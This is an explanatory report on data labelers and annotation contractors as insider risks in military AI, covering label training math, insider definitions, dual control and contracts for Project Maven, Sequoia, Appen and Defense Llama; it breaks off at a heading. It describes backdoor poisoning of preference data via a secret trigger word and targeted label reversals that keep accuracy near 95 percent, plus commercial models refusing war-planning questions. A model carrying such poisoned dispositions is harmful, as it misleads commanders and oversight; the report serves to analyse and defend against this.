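# Data labelers and annotation contractors as insiders in military AI development

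## How human labels enter a military model and why labelers count as insiders

Developers train military AI systems partly on labels, which are judgments that people record by hand. A labeler is a person who marks, writes or ranks this data. Some labelers are government employees, some work for an annotation contractor (a company that supplies labelers and their output to a developer or agency), and some do piecework through an online platform. Project Maven, the US program begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video, trained its object detectors on such labels, and labelers now do similar work for language models that answer questions about plans and intelligence. Because developers train directly on the labels, a labeler can change how a system behaves without touching its code. A labeler is therefore an insider, someone whose authorized access lets them harm a system, whether intentionally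 or through carelessness.

### A vehicle in an aerial image

Suppose a developer wants a detector, a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs and names their type. The work starts with a written guideline that lists the classes, sets the smallest object worth marking, and explains how to label awkward cases, such as a vehicle half under a tree or a pickup truck with a gun on the back. A labeler then draws a rectangle around each vehicle in an image and picks a class from the list. Each label consists of five values: two for the position of the box, two for its width and height, and one for the class.

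A reviewer may then correct the box or send it back. Some projects review every item, some review a sample, and some review nothing. Here, "unreviewed" means that nobody qualified checks the individual label before it is used. A label is therefore still unreviewed if software has confirmed only that the box lies inside the image, if the reviewer cannot tell an armored carrier from a tractor, or if an auditor looked only at other items from the same batch.

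The developer adds the accepted boxes to the training set and usually holds some back for testing. During training, the detector proposes boxes with a probability for each class, and the training program computes a penalty for every departure from the labels. The usual penalty for the class is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave the labeled class. If the detector gives "armored vehicle" 0.9 and the label agrees, the penalty is 0.11. If the labeler wrote "truck" and the detector gave that class 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The program then adjusts the detector toward "truck," even if the vehicle was armored, because the calculation compares the detector's output only with the label.

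A missing box also affects the detector, because training penalizes it for reporting a vehicle where the labeler marked none. The same labelers often label the test images under the same guideline. An error in the guideline then appears in both the training and test labels, and the detector scores well for repeating it.

### A planning question put to a language model

The second item is a prompt in which a patrol boat has stopped answering radio calls near a disputed boundary, and a staff officer asks what the commander should do first. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) describe four stages of the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prompt can be used in all of them.

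In the first stage, a labeler writes an example answer to a prompt. The answer might advise trying again to make contact and reporting to headquarters before any boat moves. These pairs of prompts and answers make up the instruction data. The developer trains the model to reproduce the answers word by word, using the same logarithmic penalty as for the vehicle's class.

The model then generates two answers to the prompt. Answer A recommends trying to contact the silent boat again and sending a report, while answer B recommends boarding it at once. A labeler picks the better answer using a criterion in the guideline, and the choice joins the preference data. In the third stage, the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the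 language model until its answers get high scores. Only the reward model scores answers in this stage, so a labeler's error can affect answers that no labeler has read.

The box in the aerial image mostly affects what a detector recognizes, while the ranked pair can affect a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendency to act a certain way across many inputs, such as refusing, deferring or escalating. If labelers regularly choose the answer that refers a decision upward, the model may come to defer on questions about aircraft or supply convoys as well as boats. Rando and Tramèr consider this ability to generalize from a few human demonstrations the technique's main advantage, but the same generalization can also spread bad judgments.

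A labeler may control the prompt as well as the ranking. In the public dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, released by the AI company Anthropic, the same person chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. The dataset's harmlessness portion holds roughly 42,500 comparisons. At an assumed pace of 30 an hour, one person would supply almost 3 percent of them in a forty-hour week.

### How a ranked pair becomes a training signal

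A ranking carries no number, only an order. To train on it, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, here *a* for answer A and *b* for answer B, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

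If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. If the labeler did choose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had assigned to B.

If the label is reversed, the data record that B won, an outcome the formula gave only a 27 percent chance. The penalty rises to about 1.31, and training pushes *a* down and *b* up with a force proportional to 0.73. This push is about 2.7 times as strong as the correct label's, because the reversed label contradicts what the reward model has already learned. The push is strongest on pairs whose ranking earlier labels had established most firmly.

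One label rarely decides the outcome, though, because the reward model fits all its pairs together. Suppose that across many comparisons like this one, honest labelers prefer A 73 percent of the time, and a random tenth of all their labels are reversed. A's recorded share falls to about 68 percent, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. A still ranks higher, and would as long as fewer than half the labels were reversed at random. But if one labeler supplied every pair on a narrow subject, such as vessels that fall silent, and reversed them all, the fitted gap on that subject would be −1, and the reward model would favor boarding.

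Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate scoring model. It replaces each answer's score with a scaled logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed earlier copy. It then puts the difference between the two answers' values into the same logistic formula.

### Which definitions of an insider fit a labeler

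Personnel security means managing the risk from people an organization has chosen to trust. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who was given legitimate access to things the organization values and betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. US official definitions count anyone with legitimate access as an insider and treat the harm separately as an "insider threat." The official approach is more useful for labelers because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

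The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps US agencies build their insider threat programs, gives the broadest definition of an insider. Mississippi State University's *Insider Threat Program* page quotes it as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources," including information, equipment, networks and systems. A labeler fits this definition because the contractor gives them an account, the images and permission to enter labels, and the training set they help write is itself a resource.

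Narrower definitions of an insider cover labelers only in part. In *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), the Department of Defense defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to its information, facilities, networks, people or resources. Such a person becomes a threat by "wittingly or unwittingly" breaking law or policy in a way that causes or might cause harm, including degraded government or company capabilities. A detector that overlooks vehicles is a degraded capability, and "unwittingly" covers careless labelers. But the department defines authorized access as holding an active card, pass or credential from one of its own organizations, and someone who logs in to a contractor's website with a company account may hold none. A labeler who faithfully applies a bad guideline also falls outside the definition of a threat, because doing so breaks no law or policy.

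The rule for companies that handle classified information is narrower still. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* limits insiders to "cleared contractor personnel," which excludes a labeler without a clearance, even one who wrote much of the training set. It also defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. The rule is therefore designed to prevent leaks, while labelers can do damage mostly through the labels they add to the training data.

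The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) counts contract personnel as employees. The minimum standards behind it concern classified information, but the guide allows agencies to apply the same practices to sensitive unclassified work. It also cites a directive that requires monitoring of user activity on unclassified systems holding information about weapons or military operations. That requirement applies to a labeling platform only if the platform counts as such a system.

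The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) offers the closest fit. It defines access as proximity to a nuclear weapon that allows "the opportunity to tamper with or damage" it. A person under escort does not have access. Applied to a training set, this definition describes labelers quite well. They have access whenever they can alter the data, and a qualified reviewer who sees each judgment serves as the escort. The comparison concerns only the position a person holds, since a wrong bounding box is far less serious than a damaged warhead.

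Labelers also differ from the insiders in most case histories. Martin and Mercer list knowledge of the organization and its security regime among an insider's advantages, and a pieceworker who sees one image at a time may have little of either. Their other observations apply more readily to labelers. Most known insiders turned harmful after joining, so a check at hiring would not have caught them, and the most dangerous are those recruited and directed by a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state. Martin and Mercer also note that the people who tune commercial AI systems tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. This is a reason to ask what checks exist, but it is not evidence that such workers are disloyal, and Martin and Mercer concede that many personnel security practices have little empirical support.

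### Dual control

Under dual control, no one can complete a sensitive act alone, because a second qualified person must be able to detect and stop a wrong one. It is modeled on the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both "must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed" and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply. NIST, the US standards agency, uses almost the same wording in its glossary entry on *two-person control*.

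The rule sets qualifications for team members as well as their number. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each member to hold a reliability certification, have completed the training, know the requirements of the task and be able to promptly detect a wrong act. Members must take immediate steps to stop such an act and then report it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the area may not pair with someone inside it.

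In the vehicle example, an analyst meets the test if they know the vehicle types, see both the image and the first labeler's box, and can reject the box before it enters the training set. A second labeler who doesn't know the vehicle types either would not meet it. Redundant labeling, in which several people label the same item and software combines their answers, meets it only if those people could recognize a wrong label and can block it. In the ranked-pair example, the second person must read both answers and know enough about planning to see why immediate boarding is the worse advice.

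The U.S. Air Force treats it as a violation when a lone person in a controlled area has the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happens. By that standard, a labeling operation with a low error rate still lacks dual control if any one person could put a judgment into the training set that nobody else was in a position to catch.

Alongside the two-person rule, the U.S. Air Force runs a separate tamper detection program that uses wires and seals to show whether someone has opened a component. An audit of finished labels is more like a seal than a second person, because it can reveal a problem and lead to a correction only after the labeler has acted alone. People who store and account for the seals are not allowed to install them. The equivalent in labeling would be to keep labelers from seeing the answers to gold items, which are test items with known answers that a contractor mixes into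 ordinary work.

Labeling roles can be partly separated even without a full reviewer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could choose the prompt and another rank the answers. The team that built the dataset they used had not tried this, because a single annotator per prompt gave good results. That judgment was about quality in ordinary conditions and has little bearing on what a hostile labeler could do.

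### Random error, shared error and sabotage

Bad labels come from three sources, and a check that works on one can fail completely on another.

Random errors are ordinary slips, such as a misplaced box, a misread answer, or a click on the wrong button. Slips by different people are mostly unrelated, so a second independent label exposes them. If two labelers each get 5 percent of items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25 percent of items. Preference data are harder to check this way because honest people disagree about them. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on unaltered data matched the human choice in 73 percent of test pairs, which they regard as strong performance on a difficult task. With that much disagreement, a single reversed ranking does not stand out.

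When many labelers make the same error, it has a common cause, such as an ambiguous guideline or a gap in what they all know. If the guideline puts every pickup truck with a covered bed in the military class, ten careful labelers will agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement will look like evidence of accurate labels. Gold items won't catch the error if the same team wrote the answers from the same guideline. Catching it requires a check from outside the team, either an independent record of what the vehicles were or a specialist who compares the guideline with real cases.

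A saboteur can choose which items to mislabel. A labeler might mark thousands of vehicles correctly and omit only one type when it is under one kind of netting. Rando and Tramèr showed that a saboteur can also corrupt preference data by reversing the rankings for prompts that contain a secret word. In both cases, average accuracy stays high, and each false label looks like a slip when viewed alone. Catching a false label before it is used requires a qualified second person to review that item. Finding the pattern later requires records of who made each label and a search for errors that cluster by subject.

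In practice, the sources of labeling errors can be hard to tell apart. A saboteur who knows that the guideline is vague about covered pickups can mislabel those vehicles, and a reviewer will probably attribute the errors to general confusion. Whoever writes the guideline can affect more labels than any labeler, since changing one sentence can cause every honest labeler to repeat the same error. Dual control over individual labels would miss this if the reviewers used the same altered guideline, so a second qualified reader needs to check changes to the guideline itself.

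## Contracts and reporting on who labeled data for Project Maven and related systems

Contract notices, leaked emails, an inspector general's report, and interviews with a few labelers and managers identify several of the companies that supplied labels for Project Maven between 2017 and 2026. These sources contain much less information about who the labelers were, or whether a qualified second person could have stopped a labeler from entering a wrong label.

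Project Maven needed a lot of hand labeling from the start. The Pentagon gave it a staff of six in April 2017 and started with video from drones such as the ScanEagle and the MQ-9 Reaper. By December, Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, people had individually labeled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January. Allen does not identify the labelers. If the total was still near 150,000, they had about six weeks to label the other 850,000 images, which would have taken about 60 people working full time at an assumed minute per image.

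He does describe one check on the results. The team trained early detectors on unfinished label sets and gave them to analysts who knew drone video, and the developers quickly learned from the analysts' reactions when they had gone wrong. This kind of check catches errors frequent enough for a user to notice. But it happens only after the team has trained a detector on the labels, so it is closer to an audit than to dual control.

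### Google and Figure Eight

Some of the early labeling went to CrowdFlower, an online crowd-work platform later renamed Figure Eight. Google emails obtained by The Intercept show that Google, which the Pentagon had brought in to build software for sorting drone footage, sent CrowdFlower raw images and labeling instructions in October 2017. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area at once instead of following a single target. Labelers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's program could learn to tell them apart. Results came quickly over the next month while engineers improved the guidelines. According to other leaked documents, the Pentagon wanted its officials to be able to select a building on screen and see the people and vehicles connected with it.

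Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in a September 2018 interview with The Intercept and said the labelers had not known they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to reveal their names but most stayed anonymous. Former labelers said they usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company receiving the data. The Intercept does not report that these former labelers had worked on Maven images.

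The available reporting leaves out much of what an assessment of insider risk would need. The Intercept does not say how many labelers or images the Maven task involved, or link any image to the person who labeled it. It is also unclear whether several people labeled each image, or whether anyone at Google reviewed individual labels. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, and crowd-work sites paid as little as $1 an hour, but these facts describe the platforms in general. The Intercept does not report whether Figure Eight limited the Maven task to certain countries. It is also unclear how much Google's images overlap with the 150,000 in Allen's count, since he was writing about ordinary drone video.

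The changes to the guidelines are the most informative detail about control. Engineers apparently looked at early results and rewrote the instructions, which is how a developer corrects an error that many labelers share, but it would do little against a lone saboteur. Because the labelers didn't know what the images were for, they had little basis for questioning an instruction that made no military sense.

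After its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven work when the first phase ended. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still labeling for the program, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer.

### Later contractors and the move to NGA

The Maven team and the Army's contracting command made the next known group of awards between September 2018 and February 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners. Redactions hide most of what each award bought, so it is unclear from the list which of these organizations, if any, supplied labels.

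The evaluation is more useful on oversight. Maven staff met contractors weekly, read test and integration reports, and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of fielding and testing. The inspector general judged this monitoring successful but found that the team had not formally documented its measures and procedures, which increased the risk of lapses as the program grew and people left. In October 2021 the team supplied a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the inspector general closed the recommendation. But inspecting an algorithm's performance is a poor way to find bad labels, because the test labels may contain the same errors.

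The inspector general had also audited the protection of military AI data in June 2020 and found that four parts of the department and two contractors had not consistently applied security controls against internal and external cyber threats. The 2022 report's summary of that audit does not name the contractors or mention labelers. Weak controls are not evidence that anyone altered data, but they do mean that the department could not assume its training data were safe from insiders.

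Maven then moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial imagery into maps and intelligence. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* dates the takeover to 2022. But in October of that year, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Congress was holding up the transfer. By September 2024, Maven had become a formal program, and NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that US commands for Europe, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific were using it, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* (2024).

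NGA bought labels for Maven from Scale AI, a San Francisco company that also produces data for language models. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, fixed-price contract worth $24 million, awarded on July 29, 2024. The agency titled it a "bridge" contract, which normally covers the gap between an expiring agreement and its replacement, so someone was probably labeling for NGA already, though the notice does not name an earlier supplier. The notice describes the product as "high-quality data labels" without giving an accuracy level, a number of labelers or a place of work. The one-year term would have ended about two months before NGA awarded the next contract. NGA's list shows no labeling contract for the interval, though the agency may have extended Scale AI's without announcing it.

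The agency's own analysts also produce training data. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the process at a conference in June 2026 (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). Computer vision software first scans an image, an analyst then works out what the objects in it mean, and the agency structures those observations and feeds them back into its AI systems.

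An NGA analyst is better placed to recognize a vehicle than an anonymous crowd worker. But the software helps choose which images analysts look at, so they may rarely get the chance to correct it when it repeatedly misses the same kind of object. MeriTalk does not report whether a second analyst reviews an observation before it enters a training set.

### The Sequoia contract

In September 2024 NGA invited bids for a much larger labeling contract called Sequoia. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labeling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. For comparison, Defense One reported that worldwide spending on data labeling in 2022 was an estimated $800 million. Sequoia supports Maven's software for detecting, tracking and classifying objects, along with other programs across NGA and the Department of Defense. It also covers natural language processing,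 so its labelers may work on text as well as images.

NGA awarded the Sequoia contract to Enabled Intelligence, of Falls Church, Virginia, on September 25, 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* gives the term as three years with an option for four more. The company opened in 2020 to label sensitive and classified data for government agencies. Its partners on Sequoia include the US subsidiary of BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and Whiteboard Federal. The published announcements do not state how the companies divide the labeling.

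Under this type of contract, the government agrees on terms with one company and then buys services through separate task orders, so the ceiling does not show how much work has been done. If spending were spread evenly over seven years and reached the ceiling, it would be about $101 million a year, roughly four times the value of Scale AI's one-year contract. NGA's list of awards, which ends on January 20, 2026, includes no Sequoia task order, although for at least one other contract the agency noted that it had issued the first order with the award. The list would not include later orders or any that NGA chose not to announce.

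Staffing figures are only a little better. In September 2022 the Governor of Virginia announced that Enabled Intelligence would add 117 jobs and more than 10,000 square feet of classified and unclassified office space. By October 2026 the company had 150 employees of all kinds in the state, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026), which carried a release from the county's economic development agency. The release does not specify how many label data or work on Sequoia. Spending of $101 million a year would be about $675,000 per employee, which suggests that orders will stay well below the ceiling, that the company will hire many more people, or that its partners and software will do a large share of the work.

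Still, these labelers are much easier to identify than the crowd workers of 2017. Seekr (2026), a software company that works with Enabled Intelligence, describes them as full-time, vetted and based in the United States, and says they include geospatial analysts and former military personnel. This description is a business partner's sales material rather than an independent check. If it is accurate, the contractor knows who its labelers are and could trace a label to an employee if it keeps the records.

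Less is public about label quality. According to the October 2026 release, the company's labelers complete geospatial training and deliver about 95 percent accuracy. The release doesn't define an error or explain who measures accuracy. A misplaced box, a wrong class and a missed vehicle might all count equally, or the figure might cover only one of them. The government's requirements may be more exact, but NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified website. The inspector general's evaluation of Maven explains that such terms usually appear in a contract's quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets the performance standards, the acceptable level of quality and the method of inspection. NGA did not include such a plan for Sequoia among the documents it released with its announcement.

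A labeler could also sabotage data while averaging 95 percent accuracy. Suppose a labeler handles 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to one rare type. If the labeler deliberately mislabels all 100 and makes ordinary mistakes on 4 percent of the rest, the total is 496 errors, and accuracy is still just over 95 percent. The detector would get no correct examples of the rare type from this labeler.

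Enabled Intelligence may be changing how it checks labels. In August 2026 it took on Seekr as a subcontractor for its national security work, including NGA programs, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. Seekr is to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality assurance. Such software can compare every label with a model's prediction, which few human teams have the resources to do. However, it does not provide dual control by itself, and it may repeat errors in earlier labels if it was trained on them. ExecutiveBiz does not report how often a person will review the labels the agents accept.

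In 2024, Whitworth announced an NGA pilot program to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence using a standard evaluation. The program could keep a poor detector out of service, whatever caused its faults. But because it certifies models rather than labels, it could catch a rare, deliberate labeling error only if the test included the affected objects.

### Maven's changing use and ownership

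The early labels served a fairly modest purpose. Before Maven began, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to choose a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, and Allen noted that the stakes were relatively low while the software only counted cars. By 2026, the name also applied to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data and identifying targets. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, called it the US military's primary AI operating system. US forces had by then carried out thousands of strikes on Iran within three weeks. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Published sources do not establish which labels, from which years, trained the detectors in use by 2026.

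Responsibility for Maven changed again on March 9, 2026, when Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg ordered oversight to move from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office within 30 days and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army. The Reuters story does not mention labeling. Sequoia was an NGA contract that other parts of the department could use, so it is unclear which office now decides how accurate Maven's labels must be or who inspects them. The Pentagon has since renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office in November to share information with the public, as its predecessor had.

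### Appen and military speech data

Military agencies have also bought recordings and transcripts from companies that rely on gig workers. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation of one such company, Appen. The Pulitzer Center also published the investigation, as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, says it has a million workers who together speak more than 500 languages. The reporters found that US agencies awarded the company $17 million in military contracts for language projects between 2005 and 2020.

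The most specific link to a weapon or vehicle involves little money. From 2015 to 2017, Appen worked on three subcontracts, valued at $287,500, to supply language data for a project called "tactical language interpreter." One mentioned the Rivet Joint, a US Air Force plane that intercepts communications. The reporters valued the Rivet Joint work at $145,000, less than 1 percent of the $17 million. They couldn't tell whether the data helped to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew.

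Two other contracts mentioned Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of telephone conversations and transcripts used to build speech recognition systems. The other was an Air Force research project on speech and audio. International sanctions made it hard to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, worked from the Kakuma refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. He typed out short recordings, some from news reports and public meetings, without knowing who wanted them. Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name. Some managers knew little more than he did, and nine former managers told the reporters that the company closely guarded the details of its military work.

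The investigation did not connect Ismail's transcripts to a defense contract or trace any interviewed labeler's output to a military system. Its headline states that gig workers in Africa have been helping the US military, but the text says only that they may have been. The reporters sent freedom of information requests to several military units. Most did not respond or found no relevant records, and one returned 720 fully redacted pages. Appen did not respond to requests for comment.

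Ismail said that recordings he got wrong came back to him, so someone or something was checking transcripts, at least on his projects. He did not describe how. Competent reviewers may have been hard to find. A former manager recalled that Somali had several dialects and unsettled spelling, and that the only dictionary his team could find translated from Italian. A reviewer who cannot follow the dialect can correct a transcript's format but may not notice that the labeler has changed what a speaker said. Such a review would fall short of dual control even if it covered every recording.

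Krystal Kauffman, a researcher who once labeled data for a living, describes similar uncertainty about satellite images in *Done Data Work?* (2026). She writes that in late 2016 she began taking tasks from a requester called GeoHIVE on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. A set of 10 to 15 images paid 25 to 65 cents. At first she marked whales, nesting cranes and solar panels. Several years later the instructions asked for "border crossings," and the examples showed footpaths and tire tracks in a desert. She stopped after a few, and then found out that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security.

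Kauffman does not establish that either department received her labels. Maxar Intelligence is now Vantor, one of the Sequoia partners, but the Sequoia announcements do not mention GeoHIVE or crowd workers. Her experience is still relevant to insider risk because she guessed at a purpose from the terrain and the instructions without being told who the client was. She quit, but another labeler with the same suspicion could have kept working and left the crossings unmarked. Her account does not make clear whether anyone would have noticed.

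### From a payment to a trained model

Contracts can show who was paid, for what kind of data and sometimes where the work took place, and interviews can add what the labelers earned and what their employers hid from them. It is harder to show that a labeler's work affected a model. An investigator would have to know which labels the person entered, which version of the training set included them, and how the model behaved when trained with and without them. The Figure Eight emails show that labelers worked on Maven images but do not link their labels to a particular detector. For the Appen labelers, even a link to a military customer is missing.

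None of these sources reports that a labeler deliberately corrupted Maven's data or Appen's, but the same gaps limit what anyone can conclude from that. An outsider could not have detected such sabotage from these sources, and a program that kept no record of who made each label would also have had trouble detecting it.

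## Who writes preference and instruction data for military language models

A military language model may reflect human judgments from three stages of training. The commercial base model, which a laboratory has already trained for ordinary customers, reflects the choices of that laboratory's labelers. Military fine-tuning then adds examples and rankings meant for defense work. A developer may also collect feedback from military users and train on it. The Pentagon can identify its own users and may know some of the people who do the fine-tuning, but there is no public evidence that it knows who labeled the base models.

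### The commercial base model

Large technology companies buy much of their labeling from intermediaries. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for the Dutch research organization SOMO, identifies at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others, including Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms where remote workers take individual tasks. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, but many recruit worldwide, so a vendor's location is weak evidence of where its labelers live.

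Silva worked from public documents and considers the list probably incomplete. It covers every kind of data work, not only the ranking of chatbot answers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories that matter most here, but Silva's sample includes only Google. Scale AI lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as customers in a job advertisement, but this is the company's own claim and doesn't specify what data OpenAI bought.

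Google's suppliers are better documented, and they have changed quickly. Appen's workers helped train the model now called Gemini until Google ended the contract in 2024 and moved the work to new suppliers. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google also cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's plans. That September, the media reported that another contractor, GlobalLogic, had fired workers improving Gemini after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.

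Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Labelers at several vendors may therefore have influenced a model that service members use. Nobody has publicly connected a particular labeler or vendor to the versions in the portal.

In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labeling services they used for their models. A military customer could demand more disclosure than the public gets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the outlet sued to obtain. It reports that the four laboratories it covers agreed to brief the Pentagon on model performance, likely risks and future capabilities. It does not report any duty to name labelers or their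 employers, although the records are heavily redacted and could contain one.

The Pentagon has also changed base models, each time exchanging one laboratory's labelers for another's. It had relied on Anthropic's models for classified work, but the two fell out over limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters about 90 percent of that work had moved to other suppliers by September 10, 2026.

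Michael wanted several suppliers so that the military would not be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. Having several might also limit the damage from one laboratory's bad labels, but only if the laboratories use different labelers. In Silva's sample, Amazon appears to use 18 vendors, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those counts total 48 across 30 vendors, so some vendors must serve more than one of the three companies. Two models from different companies could share a labeler or a vendor's training course, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that both are right.

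### AI graders and the choices left to people

Models now supply part of the feedback that labelers once gave. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choices replace human rankings. The original version used the model's choices for harmlessness and kept human rankings for helpfulness.

None of the four laboratories appears to have published what share of its feedback now comes from AI graders. Labor disputes show that people were still involved recently. In addition to the GlobalLogic dispute, employees of Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026. Silva adds that workers increasingly evaluate chatbots after release. The industry therefore has not switched completely to AI graders, but this evidence is not enough to estimate their share.

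Even where a model does all the grading, people write the principles, choose the prompts, pick the grading model and decide how many of its judgments to check. The principles serve as the grader's guideline, so someone who changes one from "prefer the answer that keeps options open" to "prefer the most decisive answer" can alter the judgment on every pair graded under it. As with any guideline, a second qualified person needs to check the change. Rerunning the same grader would probably repeat any misunderstanding.

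### Scale AI's Defense Llama

In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had tuned for military and intelligence work. Almost all public information about the model's training comes from Scale AI. According to its *Defense Llama* (2024), the data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match Pentagon rules on armed conflict and AI ethics. Scale AI's product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, describes supervised fine-tuning (training on instruction data) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, both using "data generated from our experts." The page does not give the experts' names, number or clearances.

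In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, who led Scale AI's federal delivery work, said the company built the model because commercial ones refused some questions about war planning, even on secure networks, and their informal tone put officers off. His team used supervised fine-tuning on the doctrine and law, then human feedback to set the tone. In the feedback stage, a person read the model's answer and supplied the one they would have preferred, following style guides the intelligence community had already written.

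Those style guides served as part of the labelers' guidelines, so government writers whom the labelers may never have met influenced the model's tone. The rest of the guidelines, which are not public, would have more effect on the model's disposition. Tadross said that an officer who asks for a plan and is told to seek a diplomatic solution will slam the laptop shut. But advising diplomacy is different from refusing to answer, and sometimes it is the best advice. Labelers told to reduce refusals could mark down both unless their instructions distinguished between them.

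Tadross also demonstrated Defense Llama beside another company's model. When asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least harm to a nearby civilian facility, Defense Llama discussed the target's hardness, the distance and the time available, while the other model apologized and declined. Defense Llama also answered a question about Iran's tactics that the other model refused. DefenseScoop does not identify the second model. If it was not Llama 3, some of the difference may have come from the base models. Two questions chosen by the seller are not enough to show how often Defense Llama refuses or whether its advice is sound.

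The undated job advertisement is the best clue to who the experts were. In it, Scale AI sought joint staff planning officers, who write plans involving several military branches, as its first defense experts. They would write, review and analyze strategic and operational text at the quality assurance stage of generative AI tasks, and might later train "more junior writing specialists." The six-month contract paid $10,000 a month. If the work was full time, that is about four times the hourly rate that Appen's workers on Gemini had won. The job began remotely, so the material was probably unclassified at first.

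An experienced planner knows enough for dual control on questions like the one about the silent patrol boat. It is unclear whether these reviewers read every answer before training, or could block one they thought wrong. They were also going to write text themselves, and a second planner would have to check any answers they wrote.

Scale AI's military business has since grown. The Pentagon gave the company a $100 million contract for help in sifting data and making decisions in September 2025, and raised its value to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The contract's size is evidence of demand for the company's tools, but not of how many people write training answers or who they are.

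### The Army's TRACLM models

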